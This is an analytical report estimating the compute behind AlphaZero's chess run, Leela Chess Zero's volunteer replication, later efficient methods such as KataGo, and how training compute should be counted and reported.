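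If Leela Chess Zero instead matched AlphaZero in May 2019, the total would include four more months of games. The five largest contributors alone were producing more than 800,000 games a day in January, so the total would probably rise by 100 to 200 million.

| Up to network 32585, January 2019 | Games | Time on one V100 |
|---|---|---|
| test30 only | 50–70 million | 9–13 years |
| All runs | 120–220 million | 20–40 years |
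| AlphaZero's chess run, for comparison | 44 million | (5.1 years on one first-generation TPU) |

The V100 times assume 15,000 games a day, the rate the project gave in October 2018. Games with the early small networks were quicker, but the early software was slower, so the figure for all runs is especially uncertain. The volunteers' machines ran for far longer than these totals because most weren't V100s. On Google Colab's free chips, the same games would have taken about 15 times as long.

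The volunteers paid for much of this through their electricity bills. Laskos estimated that test30 had cost $20,000 or more by mid-December, with half of that spent on games that he thought had brought almost no improvement. He didn't explain his calculation. If he was roughly right, test30 had cost more than 30 times the estimated $600 for AlphaZero's chess run.

Lc0 kept training after it matched AlphaZero, and by mid-2025 its volunteers had played more than 2.5 billion games. Between 91% and 95% of those games were played after January 2019 to train later networks, many of them larger and all aimed at beating Stockfish, which was also improving. The total is about 57 times AlphaZero's 44 million games, but because it includes these later games, that ratio overstates how many Lc0 needed to match AlphaZero.

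## How much of Leela's delay came from having fewer chips?

Having fewer chips explains most of the gap between AlphaZero's hours and Leela Chess Zero's year. In October 2018, the Leela Chess Zero project reported that its volunteers were producing about 600,000 games a day. At that rate, they would have needed 73 days to play AlphaZero's 44 million games, about 195 times as long as DeepMind's nine hours. A year is about 970 times as long as those nine hours, so everything else, including bugs, restarts and settings that DeepMind hadn't published, multiplied the time by about five.

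Those other problems also took longer because the project had fewer chips. By the time Lc0 probably matched AlphaZero, its volunteers' computers had played 120 to 220 million games, counting the failed runs. DeepMind's 5,000 TPUs could have played that many in one to two days. With that many chips, the developers would still have needed time to find their mistakes, but they wouldn't have had to wait weeks for enough games to test each correction.

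The factor of 195 depends on which month's volunteer output is used. In October, the volunteers played as many games a day as about 26 of DeepMind's TPUs, each of which finished about 23,500. In May, they played around 160,000 games a day, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018), and at that rate 44 million games would take nine months. In early September, they played about 1.2 million a day, a rate at which the same number would take five weeks.

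### One V100 against one TPU

The volunteers' machines varied too much to compare directly with DeepMind's, but the October post also gives a rate for a single data-centre chip, the V100, which produced about 15,000 games a day. That is 64% of a TPU's output, so one V100 would need about eight years to play 44 million games, while one TPU would need 5.1 years.

The two chips were doing similar work. According to Leela Chess Zero's list of training runs, test10's network had 20 blocks with 256 filters, only one block more than AlphaZero's, and the later runs of 2018 used networks of about the same size. In September 2018, ovi... quoted a message in which the search in training games was given as 800 nodes per move, the same as AlphaZero's 800 simulations.

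| | AlphaZero on one TPU | Lc0 on one V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Games a day | 23,500 | 15,000 |
| Network (blocks × filters) | 19 × 256 | 20 × 256 |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 800 |
| Positions per game | about 92 | about 135 in May 2018 |
| Moves a day | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Time for 44 million games | 5.1 years | 8.0 years |

Lc0's games seem to have been longer than AlphaZero's. The developers counted about 135 positions per game in May, while AlphaZero's published figures imply about 92. If Lc0's games were still that long in October, a V100 made 94% as many moves a day as a TPU. The games may have become shorter by then, because the project changed its rule for resigning lost games when it started test20 in August.

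AlphaZero's speed per move is uncertain too. In a TalkChess thread about the *Science* paper in December 2018, a user asked why AlphaZero's match speed had dropped from 80,000 positions a second to 60,000. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's authors, replied that he believed the preprint's figure came from the starting position, whereas the later one covered every move of the games. If the 40 milliseconds per move in training also came from the starting position, a TPU averaged only about 1.6 million moves a day, fewer than the V100.

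All this fits what Silver and colleagues reported, that a first-generation TPU is roughly as fast as a Titan V, which uses the same Nvidia design as the V100. Within days of the preprint, a TalkChess user called Milos estimated in the thread *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess* that Nvidia's design would reach half a TPU's speed and would need about ten years to play AlphaZero's games. Joost Buijs, in the same thread, expected the two chips to be about equally fast. Measured by games per day, the V100 was 64% as fast as a TPU, which falls between the two estimates.

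The figures support only a rough equality between the chips, and the 64% doesn't measure how efficient either program was. The TPUs used 8-bit arithmetic, while the volunteers' machines used more precise numbers. The Lc0 developer crem reported that converting existing networks to 8 bits had weakened them by about 300 Elo points, and test20 started without the conversion.

### Is a TPU worth ten gaming cards?

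According to the October post, one TPU has the processing power of about ten GTX 1080 Ti cards. The 1080 Ti was Nvidia's top gaming card in 2017, and many volunteers had one or something slower. That ratio looks hard to reconcile with DeepMind's comparison of a TPU to the Titan V, but the Titan V has units for low-precision matrix arithmetic that the 1080 Ti lacks, so the ratio depends on what arithmetic the gaming card does.

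In the discussion *Engine performance* (2018), Graham Jones estimated that matching AlphaZero's four-TPU match machine would take eight or nine 1080 Ti graphics cards, far fewer than the 70 suggested by jtsbad, the user who started the discussion. Jones compared peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, which are 92 trillion operations a second for a TPU and about 44 trillion for a 1080 Ti, or about two cards per TPU.

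A ratio of ten graphics cards to one TPU is about right for software using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In *Zero performance*, Pascutto (2017) measured a 1080 Ti running AlphaGo Zero's larger network at 172 evaluations a second. Each evaluation takes about 33 billion operations, so the card did 5.7 trillion operations a second, roughly half its 32-bit peak. AlphaZero's TPUs each did about 60 trillion a second in chess, or ten to eleven times as many.

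Leela's early software was further behind. In May 2018, a user named Galaga reported that the client produced nearly one game a minute on a 1080 Ti while using only 35% of the card. At that rate, one card would take 76 years to play 40 million games. A TPU played about 16 times as many games a day, even though AlphaZero's network was larger. Volunteers could speed up the project with better software as well as more hardware. One developer wanted to move everyone to the faster program, lc0, as soon as possible, although it did not yet support AMD's cards.

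### Where the 1,700 years came from

The October post gives 1,700 years as the time one computer would need to play DeepMind's games. That figure comes from an estimate Pascutto made for Go on 20 October 2017, more than six weeks before DeepMind announced AlphaZero.

Pascutto had rebuilt the 40-block network from AlphaGo Zero's longer run and timed it on a single 1080 Ti. The 1,600 simulations for one move took 9.3 seconds, compared with DeepMind's 0.4 seconds. DeepMind had reported 29 million games for that run, and Pascutto assumed 200 moves per game:

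29 million games × 200 moves × 9.3 seconds = 54 billion seconds, or about 1,700 years

Pascutto had first estimated seven years by comparing his one card with the 64 graphics chips mentioned in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Those chips trained the network, and many more machines played the games. His new estimate was so much larger that he asked the mailing list to tell him he had "missed a factor of 100 or more somewhere". Sorin Gherman replied with a link to a claim that DeepMind had used thousands of TPUs, and Pascutto agreed that this would make more sense.

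The arithmetic is sound for Go, but the chess run needed far less work.

| | Pascutto's estimate | AlphaZero's chess run |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 29 million | 44 million |
| Moves by both sides per game | 200 (assumed) | about 92 |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Operations per evaluation | 33 billion | 3 billion |
| Time on one 1080 Ti at the speed Pascutto measured | 1,700 years | 54 years |

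Most of the difference arises because each network evaluation took about 11 times as much arithmetic in Go as in chess. The October post's ratio of ten cards to a TPU gives almost the same answer for chess, since 5.1 TPU-years would be 51 years on one card. The post's two figures can't both describe the chess run.

The estimate probably lost its context gradually. According to the instructions for Pascutto's Go program, Leela Zero, recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years "on commodity hardware". That is accurate but doesn't specify the graphics card. A year later, the chess project's volunteers were reading the same number as a measure of AlphaZero.

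Pascutto thought the 1,700 years could be shortened. Another programmer, Álvaro Begué, suggested a smaller network, which would cut the work by a factor of about eight. Pascutto added that searches of 400 simulations might be enough, which would bring the total reduction to a factor of 32. He also noted that the games could still be used to train a bigger network later. Lc0 followed much the same plan in early 2018, starting with small networks and enlarging them.

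### Too few games for the training schedule

Lc0 had its first serious setback in May 2018, when its networks started getting worse. The developers fixed a bug in how the program handled the 50-move count, and the ratings rose briefly before falling again. They then calculated how often the server was reusing each position.

The volunteers were producing about 21.6 million positions a day. The server was making six networks a day, each from 50,000 training steps of 1,024 positions, so it drew 307 million positions a day and used each one 14 times on average. The developers thought the average should be one or slightly less. AlphaZero's learner drew about 0.7 positions for each one its chips produced.

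The network was overfitting. Its ratings started to rise as soon as the developers reduced the weight of the game results in training, and Leela Chess Zero took this as evidence that overfitting had done more damage than the bugs.

Both the shortage of chips and the schedule contributed to this failure. The server could have avoided the problem at the time by making a new network every two or three days. The developers planned to wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before training each network. Waiting would make progress look slower, but each network would learn from fresher data.

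During the same investigation, a developer called Error323 argued for copying DeepMind's settings wherever possible, because "none of us has the amount of compute" to find better ones scientifically. But DeepMind hadn't published all of its settings.

### What the December 2018 paper revealed

DeepMind released AlphaZero's pseudocode, a nearly runnable outline of the program, with the *Science* paper. The pseudocode settled several questions that Lc0's developers had been guessing at.

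The most costly guess concerned cpuct, the exploration setting. When the search chooses which move to follow, it adds two numbers for each move. One is *Q*, the average result so far. The other is an exploration bonus, which Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* gives as:

*U* = *c* × *P* × √*N*ₜₒₜₐₗ / (1 + *N*)

Here *c* is cpuct, *P* is the probability the network gave the move, *N* is the number of visits to that move and *N*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the number of visits to the position. A larger *c* spreads the search over more moves. The value of *c* also affects what the network learns, because the network is trained to match the distribution of visits. If *c* is too high, bad moves get too many visits and the network learns to give them too much probability.

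In AlphaZero, *c* starts at 1.25 and grows as a position collects visits, at a rate set by a second constant, 19,652. It barely changes over the 800 simulations of a training move, but after a million simulations it is about four times its starting value. Leela Chess Zero gave AlphaZero's value as 2.4, roughly double the 1.25 in the pseudocode, probably because the programs used different scales. Lai explained that AlphaZero's search scored positions from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, while Lc0 used −1 to 1. Doubling the range of *Q* means doubling *c* to keep the same balance.

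The second discovery was about temperature, the setting that controls randomness in choosing moves. The paper's main text says that AlphaZero could choose training moves in proportion to their visits, which adds variety, but doesn't say when it stopped doing so. Lc0 had applied the randomness throughout each game. In the pseudocode, AlphaZero stopped using it after 30 plies, or 15 moves by each side, and then played the most visited move. Crem couldn't tell whether this limit applied to training or only to the matches, but Lai confirmed that it applied to training.

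Pascutto thought occasional random moves in the training games explained much of Lc0's trouble with endgames. If both sides keep playing them, someone eventually blunders in a drawn endgame, and the side with the advantage wins. A network trained on many such games learns to treat drawn endgames as winnable. Lc0's developers also blamed the engine's poor endgame play mainly on their temperature settings, which control this randomness.

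The third missing detail was the value the search assigns to a move it hasn't tried yet. The pseudocode returns 0, which would mean a draw on a scale from −1 to 1. Lai said that 0 meant a loss, because the search used a scale from 0 to 1. Lc0's primer still describes AlphaZero's 0 as a draw.

This last misunderstanding probably did little harm. Lc0 had been giving an untried move a slightly lower value than the position before it. According to Lai, DeepMind had tried other starting values and found that starting an untried move as a loss worked best, since most positions have only a few good moves. Pascutto replied that this explained why Lc0's approach worked too.

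The pseudocode also listed learning-rate cuts after 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 steps. In July, a TalkChess post had described test10's schedule, with two cuts in total, as an attempt to copy what people believed DeepMind had done. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at 300,000 steps, about four hours into training and at the same step count as its second cut. Lc0's ratings usually jumped after a cut, so the second cut may help explain why AlphaZero passed Stockfish when it did.

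### What the missing settings cost

Lc0's developers tested the new information until about 17 December and concluded that AlphaZero's settings were good and their own correction for a high cpuct was bad. By 20 December, version 0.19.1 used DeepMind's constant of 19,652 by default, as Jupiter (2018) shows in *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1*. Its starting value for *c* was 3, slightly above AlphaZero's equivalent of 2.5.

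The largest loss of games was in test20, which used a cpuct of 5 and never caught up with test10. No final count of its games is available. Volunteers had played 13 million games for it by 10 September, and at 600,000 a day they would have played another 60 million across all runs by 19 December. More than 40 million of those 73 million games were for test30, which leaves roughly 30 million for test20. Laskos thought that half of test30's games by mid-December had also brought almost no improvement, which adds about 20 million to the loss.

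On these figures, the missing settings led Leela to play around 50 million extra games, slightly more than AlphaZero played in its entire chess run. Playing that many games would take a single V100 nine years, or the volunteers 12 weeks at their October rate. DeepMind's TPUs would have played them in about ten hours.

The estimate is rough because test20 differed from test10 in other ways, and some of test30's experiments might have happened anyway. On the other hand, the 50 million figure excludes any waste the constant temperature caused in the earlier runs. The wasted games also drove away some of the people supplying the chips. Lc0's December report says the lack of progress was hurting morale and the number of contributors had dropped. That number started to rise again once test30 produced better networks.

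Lai defended DeepMind's decision not to release AlphaZero's code, writing that the program was closely tied to Google's systems and that the ideas and algorithms mattered more than the implementation. Lc0's history partly supports him, because test10 was already about as strong as Stockfish 8 in August 2018, before the pseudocode came out. But the pseudocode came out a year after the preprint, and publishing a few lines of settings in the meantime could have saved the volunteers months of work.

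It's harder to say how much strength Lc0 gained from the settings. On 7 December, Laskos estimated that to match AlphaZero's results, Lc0's best networks needed hardware 2.5 times as favourable, relative to Stockfish's, as AlphaZero had. A test30 network did about as well as AlphaZero in January, but the developers had also cut the learning rate since the estimate, so the improvement didn't come from the settings alone.

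With enough chips, the developers could have found a good cpuct without DeepMind's help. DeepMind could have played the self-play games for ten full-length runs, each with a different value, in less than four days. The volunteers, at 600,000 games a day, would have needed two years.

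## How much computing would the same strength take with later methods?

Later methods could probably reach AlphaZero's chess strength with a tenth to a fifth of the roughly 10²² operations AlphaZero used. Nobody has tested this directly. The estimate comes mainly from Go, where several groups have rebuilt DeepMind's method and one measured how much computing its changes saved.

A better algorithm reaches the same superhuman strength with fewer operations, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Newer chips also do more operations a second, and rental prices change from year to year, so a difference between two training bills can reflect all three.

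### From 2,000 GPUs to 27

Facebook's ELF OpenGo is a useful baseline because its makers published their hardware, code and games. It became superhuman after nine days on 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips, or 432,000 GPU-hours. It played 20 million games over the full 16-day run, so if the pace was steady, it had played about 11 million by the end of day nine.

The evidence for "superhuman" is good but indirect. Tian and colleagues arranged 20 games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and their program won all of them. However, that program was an earlier prototype, and its training method changed during training. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger.

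*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on about 27 V100s. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years, while ELF OpenGo had used 74 by the time Facebook picked its final network. Both projects used the same kind of chip, so none of this roughly 50-fold difference comes from better hardware. Wu got a similar factor by counting network evaluations and weighting them by network size. In three 400-game matches on one V100, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games, whether the programs had equal numbers of simulations or equal time.

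One of Wu's changes was to vary the number of simulations per move. AlphaZero ran 800 for every training move, but its network was learning both to predict results and to choose moves, which benefit from different amounts of search. Each game has only one result, so learning to predict results takes many games, which shallow searches produce with less computing. Learning to choose moves takes deep searches, because a shallow search mostly repeats the network's initial prediction.

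KataGo searched a random quarter of its moves fully, using up to 600 simulations a move at first and up to 1,000 later. It searched the rest with up to 100 simulations at first and up to 200 later, and trained only on the fully searched positions. The average was therefore at most 225 simulations a move at first and 400 later, while ELF OpenGo used 1,600.

Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score, who would own each point on the board, and the opponent's next move. Errors in the ownership predictions showed which part of the board the network had misjudged, which the result of a game alone doesn't show.

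To measure each technique, Wu removed it and trained for about two days. Researchers call this an ablation.

| Technique removed | Elo lost | Speed-up from having it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of simulations | 87 | 1.37 times |
| Making the search try unlikely moves, then leaving the wasted visits out of training | 53 | 1.25 times |
| Summaries of the whole board inside the network (global pooling) | 176 | 1.60 times |
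| Predicting the opponent's reply | 74 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 190 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 161 | 1.55 times |

The speed-ups multiply to about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspected that several techniques would have helped more in longer runs, and that differences in software and infrastructure accounted for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a network that needed about a twenty-fourth as much computing to run as its final one, and the ablations didn't test that choice.

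### Fifty times less than what?

The factor of 50 is relative to ELF OpenGo, a rather compute-intensive version of AlphaZero's method that ran twice as many simulations per move as AlphaZero did.

The reduction in computing depends on which of AlphaZero's Go runs is compared with KataGo. The 34-hour run in the preprint took 170,000 TPU-hours for self-play, and KataGo took about 12,300 GPU-hours. If a V100 is roughly as fast as a first-generation TPU, KataGo used about a fourteenth as much chip time as that run and less than a hundredth as much as DeepMind's later 13-day run. Nobody outside DeepMind could test which of those runs KataGo matched in strength.

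Wu gives a third figure, 41 TPU-years, for DeepMind's main Go run. That equals three days on 5,000 chips, which matches neither published duration. The 34-hour run comes to 19 TPU-years and the 13-day run to 178. The factor of 50 doesn't use AlphaZero's figures, so the mismatch doesn't affect it.

The computing needed also depends on how strong the program has to be. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's first major run took 513 V100 days, while its latest networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000. Both versions were superhuman, but the later one had taken at least 29 times as much computing.

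### A Go program for $3,000

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt a strong Go program, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that work which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". He had received a donation of about $10,000 and spent perhaps $4,000 on exploration and $3,000 on the final run. *AutoGo* reports that the best resulting program wins 77% of its games against the latest stable release of KataGo.

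However, this program had help that AlphaZero didn't have. Jang trained it against KataGo using best-response training, in which the opponent stays fixed and the program learns to beat it. At the time of the interview, Jang was still checking whether the system could learn from scratch. The program's website, AutoGo, describes it as "trained from self-play", which leaves out KataGo's contribution.

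The $3,000 is therefore the cost of catching up once a strong opponent is freely available. It excludes the thousands of GPU-days that went into KataGo. Jang said in the interview that being first always takes much more computing than catching up.

The win rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Jang both trained and tested the program against KataGo. A program can learn to beat one opponent without becoming stronger against others. For example, the attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses.

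Jang also relied on Anthropic's Claude models to write code and run experiments. They were good at tuning settings and running experiments, but Jang found them poor at deciding what to try next and often had to point them towards bugs. The donation was in GPU credits, so the budget doesn't cover Claude or Jang's time.

Jang found that KataGo's method of varying the number of simulations didn't make much difference in this project, and that its extra prediction targets weren't needed when the program started by learning from a strong opponent. Jang called this a preliminary guess, but it is a reason not to treat Wu's speed-ups as fixed multipliers.

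### Seven gaming cards and no search

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go program that learned from scratch. It trained for five months on seven RTX 2080 Ti gaming graphics cards, without tree search.

QZero's network estimates the value of every possible move. After a move, training adjusts that move's estimate to match the network's estimate of the position that followed. This works badly at the start, when all the estimates are random. Three attempts to begin this way failed, with the network giving every move the same value. When Liu and Wang instead began by training the network on the final results of games, all three attempts succeeded.

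One card played the games and the other six trained the network. This reverses AlphaZero's division of hardware, because playing games without search takes little computing.

When Liu and Wang call QZero's performance comparable to AlphaGo's, they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search, which had a rating of about 2,200. QZero reached 5 dan on an online server, which they estimate is equivalent to a rating of 2,000 to 2,100. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800, so QZero is well short of superhuman.

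QZero's training took about 25,000 GPU-hours, with seven cards running for five months. That is twice KataGo's total, although the cards were different. QZero's total includes two months in which Liu and Wang kept changing the settings, and the program was still improving when they tested it. They took most of the network's design from AlphaGo Zero.

### How much training can search replace?

QZero's rating would probably have been higher with search during play. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A program's strength therefore depends on how much computing it uses both in training and in choosing each move.

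Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how they trade off in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. All of this took about 500 GPU-hours.

Between random and perfect play, the best available network gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a program needs about 1.6 times as much training compute to become 100 points stronger. Each one-step increase in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play.

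On the largest board, ten times as much training could reduce the search needed during play by a factor of about 15. Jones had expected search to take less computing than training for the same gain in strength, and suggests as an explanation that search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position.

These rates may not hold for chess. Jones warns that the smooth relationship between computing and strength could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules. The figure of 500 points also assumes that the network grows with the amount of computing, because each network in the experiment eventually stopped improving.

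### A chess run for $43

The closest recent counterpart to AlphaZero's chess run is much smaller. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from random weights using only self-play on eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming cards. The run lasted two and a half days and cost $43.20 in rent. It produced 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulations.

Braun doesn't give the number of operations, but the network's size allows an estimate. The final network has 14 blocks with 160 filters each, so one evaluation takes about 0.8 billion operations, compared with 3 billion for AlphaZero's. An earlier, smaller network took about 0.45 billion. By this estimate, the whole run took between 5 × 10¹⁹ and 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1% of AlphaZero's total.

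Part of the saving came from choosing positions carefully. About half the games started from positions in earlier games where the search had found a promising move that the program hadn't played. Training also favoured positions where the search had changed the network's first guess the most.

Braun's program did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, as AlphaZero's TPUs did. When an ordinary network was converted to 8-bit after training, it agreed with the original on the best move in only 13% to 26% of positions. Lc0's developers had also lost a lot of strength this way. Braun solved the problem by redesigning the network and simulating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapted to it.

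KataGo's mixture of quick and full searches didn't help when Braun tried it in chess. In one version, the quick searches used 43% of the simulations, but their positions weren't used as main training examples. Games of Go are long, so it helps to finish them with less computing, but chess games are shorter and the network was already learning to predict their results. Braun went back to giving every recorded move the same search limit, which rose from 300 to 600 during the run.

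Braun kept several of KataGo's other ideas, including global pooling and starting with a small network. Most of Braun's comparisons used a single training run or a fixed set of old games, so they don't show how much each idea contributed to the final strength.

The program is strong, but there is no evidence that it matches AlphaZero. Using 100,000 simulations a move, it scored 53% over 100 games against Stockfish 13, which was limited to 200,000 positions a move. In DeepMind's 2017 match, Stockfish 8 examined about 70 million positions a second for a minute on each move. Stockfish 13 is a better program than Stockfish 8, but the limit is a severe handicap.

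AlphaZero also searched much more during play. At 80,000 positions a second, it could examine 4.8 million in a minute, 48 times as many as Braun's program. If the trade-off between training and search found in Hex applied to chess, that much extra search would improve play about as much as 27 times the training.

Braun's measurements suggest that more search would strengthen the program modestly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 simulations added 137 Elo points, so another 48-fold increase would add about 230 at the same rate, and probably less because the gains were shrinking. Without any search, the program's rating fell from 3,251 to 1,658.

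### A hypothetical: AlphaZero's chess run at 2026 prices

AlphaZero's chess result took 10²² operations. KataGo's factor of 50 is a starting point for estimating how much less computing it would take to repeat that result today, starting from the rules alone.

That factor is too large for chess because the Go-specific inputs and the ownership and score targets account for a factor of about 2.6. Dividing that out leaves about 20, and halving the result to about 10 roughly allows for ELF OpenGo's extra simulations. Alternatively, the factor between KataGo and AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run is 14, and removing the same Go-specific gains leaves about 5.

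Each card in Braun's run cost about 9 cents an hour and did between 29 and 46 trillion operations a second, roughly half to three-quarters of the speed each of AlphaZero's TPUs achieved. These are the cards' speeds while running a complete chess training system, so there is no need to guess the utilisation.

| Assumed efficiency gain | Operations | Rental cost at Braun's rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (AlphaZero's method) | 10²² | $5,400–$8,600 |
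| 5 times | 2 × 10²¹ | $1,100–$1,700 |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | $540–$860 |
| 50 times (KataGo against ELF OpenGo) | 2 × 10²⁰ | $110–$170 |

If later methods needed a tenth of AlphaZero's operations, the run would take 6,000 to 9,600 card-hours. That is one to two months on eight cards, far longer than AlphaZero's nine hours.

The price in the first row has fallen without any improvement in the method. Renting hardware for the same work in early 2018 would have cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000, at least 11 times as much. Some of that drop comes from replacing a large cloud company's chips with cheap gaming cards rather than from technical progress. Still, cheaper computing may have reduced the bill by more than better algorithms have.

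The weakest part of the table's calculation is the assumption that the savings measured in Go would hold in chess up to AlphaZero's level. A budget of 10²¹ operations is 12 to 20 times what Braun used, but running Braun's program for longer probably wouldn't be enough to reach that level. When Braun continued the training, progress slowed so much that further runs seemed likely to add tens of Elo points rather than hundreds. Braun also tried a larger network, which matched the smaller one but didn't clearly surpass it.

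Starting from existing games or a strong engine could cut the cost further, as it did for Jang, but the result would no longer be comparable to AlphaZero's because AlphaZero started from only the rules. Someone starting from the rules would also have to pay for experiments to find a training method that keeps improving the program. Jang's experiments cost more than the final run. At the same ratio, a chess project with a tenfold efficiency gain would cost about $1,300 to $2,000 in total.

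## What should count as training compute, and how should it be reported?

A training compute figure should include the operations that generated the training data, but list them separately from those that updated the weights. In AlphaZero's chess run, updating the weights took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations and generating games through self-play took about 380 times as many, so a total is hard to interpret unless the report states which of the two it covers.

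Published figures for training compute aren't all counted the same way. Epoch AI's table of AI systems lists AlphaZero with 5,064 chips but only 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/88 of the self-play total.

### Where the low figure probably comes from

The chip count is the preprint's 5,000 self-play TPUs plus its 64 learner TPUs. The operations seem to cover only the 64:

64 TPUs × 180 × 10¹² FLOP a second × 32,400 seconds × 30% = 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

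The table doesn't show the calculation, so this is an inference. But the match is close, and 30% is the bottom of the range Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives for typical utilisation. The figure could include self-play only if the 5,000 chips ran at less than 1% of their peak speed.

Even for the learner alone, 1.1 × 10²⁰ is probably about four times too high. The calculation uses a speed of 180 trillion operations a second, which is the speed of a board with four chips. If the preprint's 64 TPUs were single chips, the same calculation gives 2.8 × 10¹⁹, very close to the total from counting training steps.

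Epoch AI's estimation guide defines training compute as the total used to train a model, including any pretrained models it uses as components. The guide has no rule for self-play or other generated data, so whoever filled in the AlphaZero entry had to decide whether to count the compute that generated it. Anyone who took that entry as the total for the whole run would be off by more than a factor of 31, the error the guide allows for in its least certain category.

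Another entry in the table seems to follow the opposite rule. NASv3 was a Google system from 2016 that designed neural networks. It proposed a design, trained a network with it, and used the network's performance to improve its next proposals. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) counts the training of all 12,800 candidate networks, which took between 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. Training one candidate took only about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI lists 2.2 × 10²¹, so its figure evidently includes all the candidates.

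Like AlphaZero's games, each of those candidates produced a result for another network to learn from. If the candidates are counted but the games are not, NASv3 appears to have used 20 times as much compute as AlphaZero. When both are counted, AlphaZero's chess run used more than four times as much compute as NASv3.

OpenAI also plotted AlphaZero on its chart, but didn't print a value, show its working or say which game the point represents. OpenAI's value for AlphaGo Zero makes sense only if self-play is included. If self-play is included for AlphaZero too, its point should be near 110 petaflop/s-days for chess or 460 for the preprint's Go run. Counting only the learner would put the chess figure at 0.3.

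### Should the games count?

The compute used to generate the self-play games should count, mainly because AlphaZero couldn't have learned chess without them. Anyone repeating the run from the rules alone would have to generate them again. The games also supplied the better moves that the network learned to imitate. OpenAI chose to measure compute per model because it expected that number to track how powerful the best models are. A measure that left out 99.7% of AlphaZero's operations would do that poorly.

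On the other hand, when a network learns from ready-made data, nobody counts the work of producing that data. AlexNet's total leaves out the effort of the people who took and labelled its photographs. If AlphaZero had learned from grandmasters' games, nobody would have counted the grandmasters' thinking either. Counting only the weight updates treats self-play and ready-made data alike. By that measure, AlphaZero's chess run was about 55 times as large as AlexNet's, compared with about 20,000 times when self-play is included.

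Suppose DeepMind had saved all 44 million games and given them to another team, along with a record of which positions the learner used at each step. The team could have trained essentially the same network with 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The two networks would play equally well, but DeepMind's training compute would be 380 times as large. Training compute therefore depends on how a network was trained, and nobody can work it out from the finished network.

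The comparison with AlexNet is a good reason to publish the learner's figure, but a weak reason to leave out the figure for self-play. The human effort behind AlexNet's training data isn't computing, so it doesn't belong in a compute total, whereas self-play used nearly all of the 5,000 TPUs' time. Someone comparing learning algorithms may want only the compute used for weight updates, while someone asking who could afford to repeat the run needs both figures. The two should be reported separately, because readers can't split a single total without redoing the calculation.

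### AlphaZero's place among large runs

The table uses Epoch AI's values for the other systems.

| System | Published | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image recognition | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Microsoft's MSRA, image recognition | February 2015 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaZero, chess, learner only | December 2017 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Inception v3, image recognition | December 2015 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
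| AlphaZero, Epoch AI's entry | December 2017 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaGo Lee | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| RoBERTa Large, language model | July 2019 | 8.5 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaZero, chess, with self-play | December 2017 | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaZero, all three games, with self-play | December 2017 | 5.8 × 10²² |
| OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2 | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² |
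| GPT-3, language model | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

Counting only the learner, the chess run used about as much compute as an image-recognition network from early 2015. With self-play included, it used more than a language model released 19 months later. Adding the preprint's shogi and Go runs makes the total six times as large, so an entry labelled only "AlphaZero" also needs to name the game.

AlphaZero's chess run took about five times as many operations as Epoch AI lists for AlphaGo Lee. Yet Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero is only about 6% of its value for AlphaGo Lee, and less than a third of its value for AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European Go champion in 2015. Someone tracing the history of DeepMind's programs could wrongly conclude from these entries that DeepMind had found a way to train with far less computation.

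### How AlphaGo shaped the growth figures

OpenAI's best-known finding, that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, depends on counting self-play. If each step of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used 2,048 positions, as in the three-day run, the learner's total was:

3.1 million steps × 2,048 positions × 3 × 33 × 10⁹ FLOP = 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 7 petaflop/s-days, or 1,300 times AlexNet's total. If self-play were excluded, the largest run for which OpenAI published its calculations would be Google's translation system, at 79 petaflop/s-days, or about 14,000 times AlexNet. That value is also uncertain, because OpenAI multiplied its estimate by about 32 to account for the much larger amount of data used by Google's production model. Without this adjustment, the figure is 2.5 petaflop/s-days.

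The growth rate changes much less than the total. AlphaGo Zero came out about five years after AlexNet. Over that time, a 300,000-fold rise means a doubling every 3.3 months, and a 14,000-fold rise means a doubling every 4.4 months.

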